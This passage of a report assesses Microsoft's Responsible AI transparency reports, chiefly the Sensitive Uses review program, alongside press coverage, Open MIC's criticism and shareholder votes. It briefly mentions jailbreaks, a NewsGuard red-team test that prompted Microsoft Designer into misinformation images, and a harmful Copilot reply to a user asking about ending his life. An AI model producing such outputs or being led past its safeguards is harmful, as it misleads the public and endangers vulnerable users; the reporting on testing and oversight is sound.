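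The Sensitive Interactions Policy sets formal requirements for scenarios in which AI has open-ended conversations, remembers people and adapts to them over time. It is separate from the Sensitive Uses program, despite the similar name. It requires developers to use techniques that prevent the AI from behaving too much like a person, and sets boundaries to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with it. Young people get stronger protections. Microsoft's consumer products also have age-based access controls and special responses to signs of self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

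The memory guidance and the Sensitive Interactions Policy cover some of the same topics, but Microsoft did not say that one led to the other or that any particular Sensitive Uses case led to the policy.

The 2026 report says more about the purpose of this policy than the 2025 report did about any early-steer guidance, but it still describes the rules only in general terms. For example, it doesn't explain which behaviour counts as too human, or how developers should test for it. Microsoft has published other internal rules in full, including the 2022 version of the Responsible AI Standard and its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers severe risks from the most advanced models. Outsiders can examine the requirements in those documents, which they can't do with only a list of guidance topics.

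## How outsiders have judged the disclosures

Outsiders have written very little about the Sensitive Uses figures. Some journalists repeated the percentages and others left them out. The only direct criticism appears to be one sentence by Open MIC, an American nonprofit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology and media companies. Outsiders have commented more on the transparency reports as a whole, and on how much Microsoft tells shareholders about the risks of its AI. Most of that commentary doesn't mention Sensitive Uses, so it is weak evidence for or against the program.

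### Press and legal coverage

McKay reported in *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a 2024 article on the technology site Maginative, that nearly 70% of the cases reviewed in 2023 related to generative AI. The article did not give the total of 300 cases, so readers could not tell how many cases that percentage represented.

A year later, Quinn treated the 77% figure similarly in *New Report Lifts the Lid on Microsoft’s Responsible AI Development*, an article on the news site DIGIT, repeating it and writing that Microsoft seemed proudest of this program. The article also said that Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, but did not point out that the report had no such number for Sensitive Uses. Neither McKay nor Quinn asked what made a case "generative", or whether a larger share meant more risk.

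Other coverage skipped the figures:

- JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a legal commentary from 2024, concentrated on Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims.
- TechRadar's *Microsoft says “Responsible AI” is now its biggest priority* summarised the 2025 report's main themes and did not notice the missing total either.
- Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*, covered the 2026 report without mentioning that it had brought back an annual case count.

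The 2025 report omits the total that the 2024 report gave. This is easy to miss, because a reader has to remember that the earlier report included a total and could mistake the count of release reviews for it.

Some journalists were sceptical of the 2024 report as a whole. AI Business' *Microsoft Highlights Responsible AI Efforts in New Report* called it an attempt by Microsoft to present itself as focused on safety. Nguyen discussed the report alongside recent failures, including a harmful reply from Copilot to a user who had asked about ending his life. Microsoft said the user had tried to manipulate the chatbot, which he denied. These incidents are evidence that Microsoft's safeguards sometimes fail. But Nguyen did not say whether any of the products had gone through a Sensitive Uses review, so the incidents can't show whether those reviews work.

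### The one direct criticism

After refiling a shareholder proposal at Microsoft in July 2024, Open MIC wrote that employees had flagged over 300 potentially damaging applications in 2023 (Microsoft's figure was 300). It added that the 2024 report did not give the number that the company's leaders had validated or the kinds of hazard involved.

The complaint about validation is fair, although the Sensitive Uses team, not the company's leadership, normally decides whether a project qualifies. If only 100 of the 300 submissions had met the criteria, the program's caseload would have been much smaller than the headline number. The complaint about hazards is overstated, because the 2024 report did describe two kinds of risk, false statements about people and analysts' exposure to harmful material, though it did not say how common either was.

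Microsoft wrote in the foreword to its 2025 report that stakeholder feedback had informed the new edition. That edition included more about typical risks in health and scientific research, which partly answers the complaint about hazards. Microsoft did not disclose how many submissions qualified in either the 2025 or the 2026 edition, so Open MIC's stronger criticism still applies.

### Open MIC's view of the whole report

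Open MIC thought the 2024 report explained Microsoft's internal structure better than anything the company had published before. Its main objection was that the report described methods without results. For example, Microsoft explained how it looks for jailbreaks, in which users get around a system's safeguards, but not how often they succeed. Open MIC reasoned that if Microsoft regularly measures this risk, it must have some data on it.

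Open MIC praised one case study as a model for the rest. NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, had asked the image generator Microsoft Designer for pictures supporting well-known false stories. According to Microsoft, 12% of the 275 resulting images contained problematic content. Microsoft then improved the safeguards, tested again and found a rate of 3.6%. Open MIC valued the combination of numbers, an outside tester and a clear response to a bad result.

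The case study is weaker than this praise suggests. Microsoft ran and judged the second test itself, and wrote that it had reused the prompts that "had previously resulted in problematic content". If it left out the others, the 3.6% applies to a smaller and harder set of prompts than the 12%. The improvement would then be larger than the two percentages suggest, but Microsoft would have missed any prompts that passed the first test and would now fail. Even so, the Sensitive Uses examples include nothing comparable.

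Microsoft gave a partly technical explanation for the limited data. It wrote in the same report that measuring misleading images at scale was still an open research question, and announced a collaboration with Princeton researchers to work on it. That explanation is reasonable for misinformation but doesn't apply to Sensitive Uses outcomes, which Microsoft would only need to count.

The report describes several of Microsoft's 30 responsible AI tools, including PyRIT, a program for automated red teaming, and gives download or copying figures for two. Open MIC was therefore wrong on at least one point when it wrote that the report gave no details of these tools.

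### Shareholder proposals

Open MIC wanted measurements because it was campaigning for Microsoft to assess the risks that AI-generated misinformation posed to the company and the public, and to report how well its countermeasures worked. The proposal, which Open MIC made with the investment firm Arjuna Capital and others, received 21.20% of the vote in 2023, according to *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*, a page in a database run by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment.

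Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded to the proposal at the 2023 meeting. GeekWire's *Nirvana’s Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety* quotes him as saying that the company had developed "an entire AI safety architecture" for each of its applications. He added that the public also wanted laws that held every business to common standards. His answer described what Microsoft had built rather than how well it worked, which was the subject of the proposal.

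Open MIC noted that the first transparency report followed this vote and covered some of the same issues. The vote may have influenced the report's contents, but it wasn't the reason for the report, because Microsoft had promised an annual one months earlier. Open MIC and its partners decided that the report did not meet their request and submitted another proposal. Shareholders rejected that proposal too, along with two others about AI, at the December 2024 meeting covered in GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks to its business*.

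Another proposal asked Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks prevent, identify and address customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. It received 26.34% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. The filers argued that Microsoft doesn't explain how it checks what customers do with its products or report whether the checks work. According to the filers, Microsoft says it carries out such checks continuously. But Microsoft has acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers.

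That limit also matters for Sensitive Uses, because a reviewer can set conditions for a product without being able to see whether every customer follows them. But the proposal mentions neither the program nor the transparency reports, so the vote is not a judgment on either. Shareholders may also vote for or against a proposal for reasons unrelated to Microsoft's existing disclosures, such as cost.

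One shareholder document does refer to Sensitive Uses. Glass Lewis (2024), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, considered a proposal about military uses of Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset, and included the Sensitive Uses review and the three criteria in its overview of the company's policies. It took this description from Microsoft's human rights report, not the transparency reports. It gave no case counts and did not say whether the headset had been reviewed.

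Microsoft's chief executive defended the military headset contract by saying that the company would not withhold technology from democratically elected institutions. His defense was about which customers Microsoft should serve, not what a Sensitive Uses review of the headset would have required.

### The reports against Microsoft's own promise

In May 2023, Microsoft promised a yearly report on its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" in managing AI. No outside assessment seems to have checked the Sensitive Uses pages against those four terms, so the comparison below is this report's own. Microsoft did not define the terms. Its promise covered all of its AI work, so weak reporting on one program would not necessarily break it.

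| Promised subject | Reported for Sensitive Uses | Main gaps | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Criteria for review, duty to submit projects | Text of the early-steer guidance | Mostly reported |
| Systems | Stages of review, reviewers' expertise, oversight | Number of cases sent to the Panel | Mostly reported |
| Progress | Some case counts, trends | Total for 2024, consistent categories | Partly reported |
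| Performance | Test or user results for a few products | Outcomes, review times, compliance, outside audit | Barely reported |

The reports explain Microsoft's policy on which projects need a review and why. Its 2026 report adds that the rules now also apply when Microsoft deploys another company's AI application. Teams must check whether their use is restricted or sensitive. They can't go ahead with a restricted use, and a sensitive one goes to review. Microsoft does not say whether the 450+ cases include any of these deployments. It is also working to match its criteria to the categories that new laws treat as high-risk, such as law enforcement and biometric identification.

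A reader of the reports can follow a project from the impact assessment to the final requirements. The 2025 report lists the reviewers' backgrounds, from cybersecurity to social science and law. According to the reports, two groups oversee Microsoft's AI program. A council of senior executives meets every quarter, and a board committee receives regular updates. The reports do not specify how often a Sensitive Uses decision reaches either group.

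The case counts show that the Sensitive Uses program has become busier, but they don't measure whether its reviews have improved. Microsoft could show improvement by reporting, for instance, whether fewer reviewed products caused serious incidents after release. Even the growth in cases is hard to follow, because the total for 2024 is missing and the categories change.

Microsoft does not publish how many projects its reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions or refused. These numbers would need some explanation, because a low refusal rate could mean that reviewers are lenient or that they help developers fix problems early enough to avoid a refusal. Reporting how often a review changed a product would help distinguish between the two.

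The Sensitive Uses pages also don't include how long reviews take. The 2026 report gives the dates when Copilot Cowork reached early users (late March 2026) and became generally available (June), but not when its developers submitted it for review. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the reviewers had to examine it.

As evidence of compliance after a review, Microsoft gives individual examples, such as the monitoring of Copilot for Security. It does not say how many teams met their conditions or what happened to any that didn't.

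Confidentiality is not a convincing reason to leave out all of these totals. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft acknowledged a tension between transparency and security, and gave AI models' internal parameters as an example of what many experts think companies should keep secret. That passage does not mention review outcomes. In the same paper, Microsoft supported a public national register showing where and how organisations use high-risk AI systems. Such a register would reveal much more about individual projects than a yearly count of refusals.

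Microsoft already publishes this kind of breakdown for its Security Response Center, which investigates reports of flaws in Microsoft products. According to the 2026 report, the Center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of these became full AI safety or security cases. It classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as "not a safety harm", and could not reproduce the problem in another 4.5%, so about 40% of the cases did not lead to a confirmed problem. An equivalent breakdown for Sensitive Uses would give the number of submissions that qualified and the shares that reviewers approved, changed or refused.

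The remaining gap is in outside auditing. As Mitchell reported, Microsoft holds certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot under ISO 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for how organisations manage AI. Certification is evidence that an outside auditor checked Microsoft's management processes, possibly including Sensitive Uses, but it does not show whether the program's individual decisions were sound. Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general AI testing in the year covered by the 2026 report, but those firms assessed its technology rather than its reviewers.

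In 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones asked the board for an independent review of how the company handles reports of AI incidents. According to Glass Lewis, he had already reported disturbing output from the image generator Copilot Designer to the Office of Responsible AI, which also runs Sensitive Uses. Microsoft acknowledged his concerns but kept the product on the market. By 2026 it had updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI, though it did not link the change to his case.
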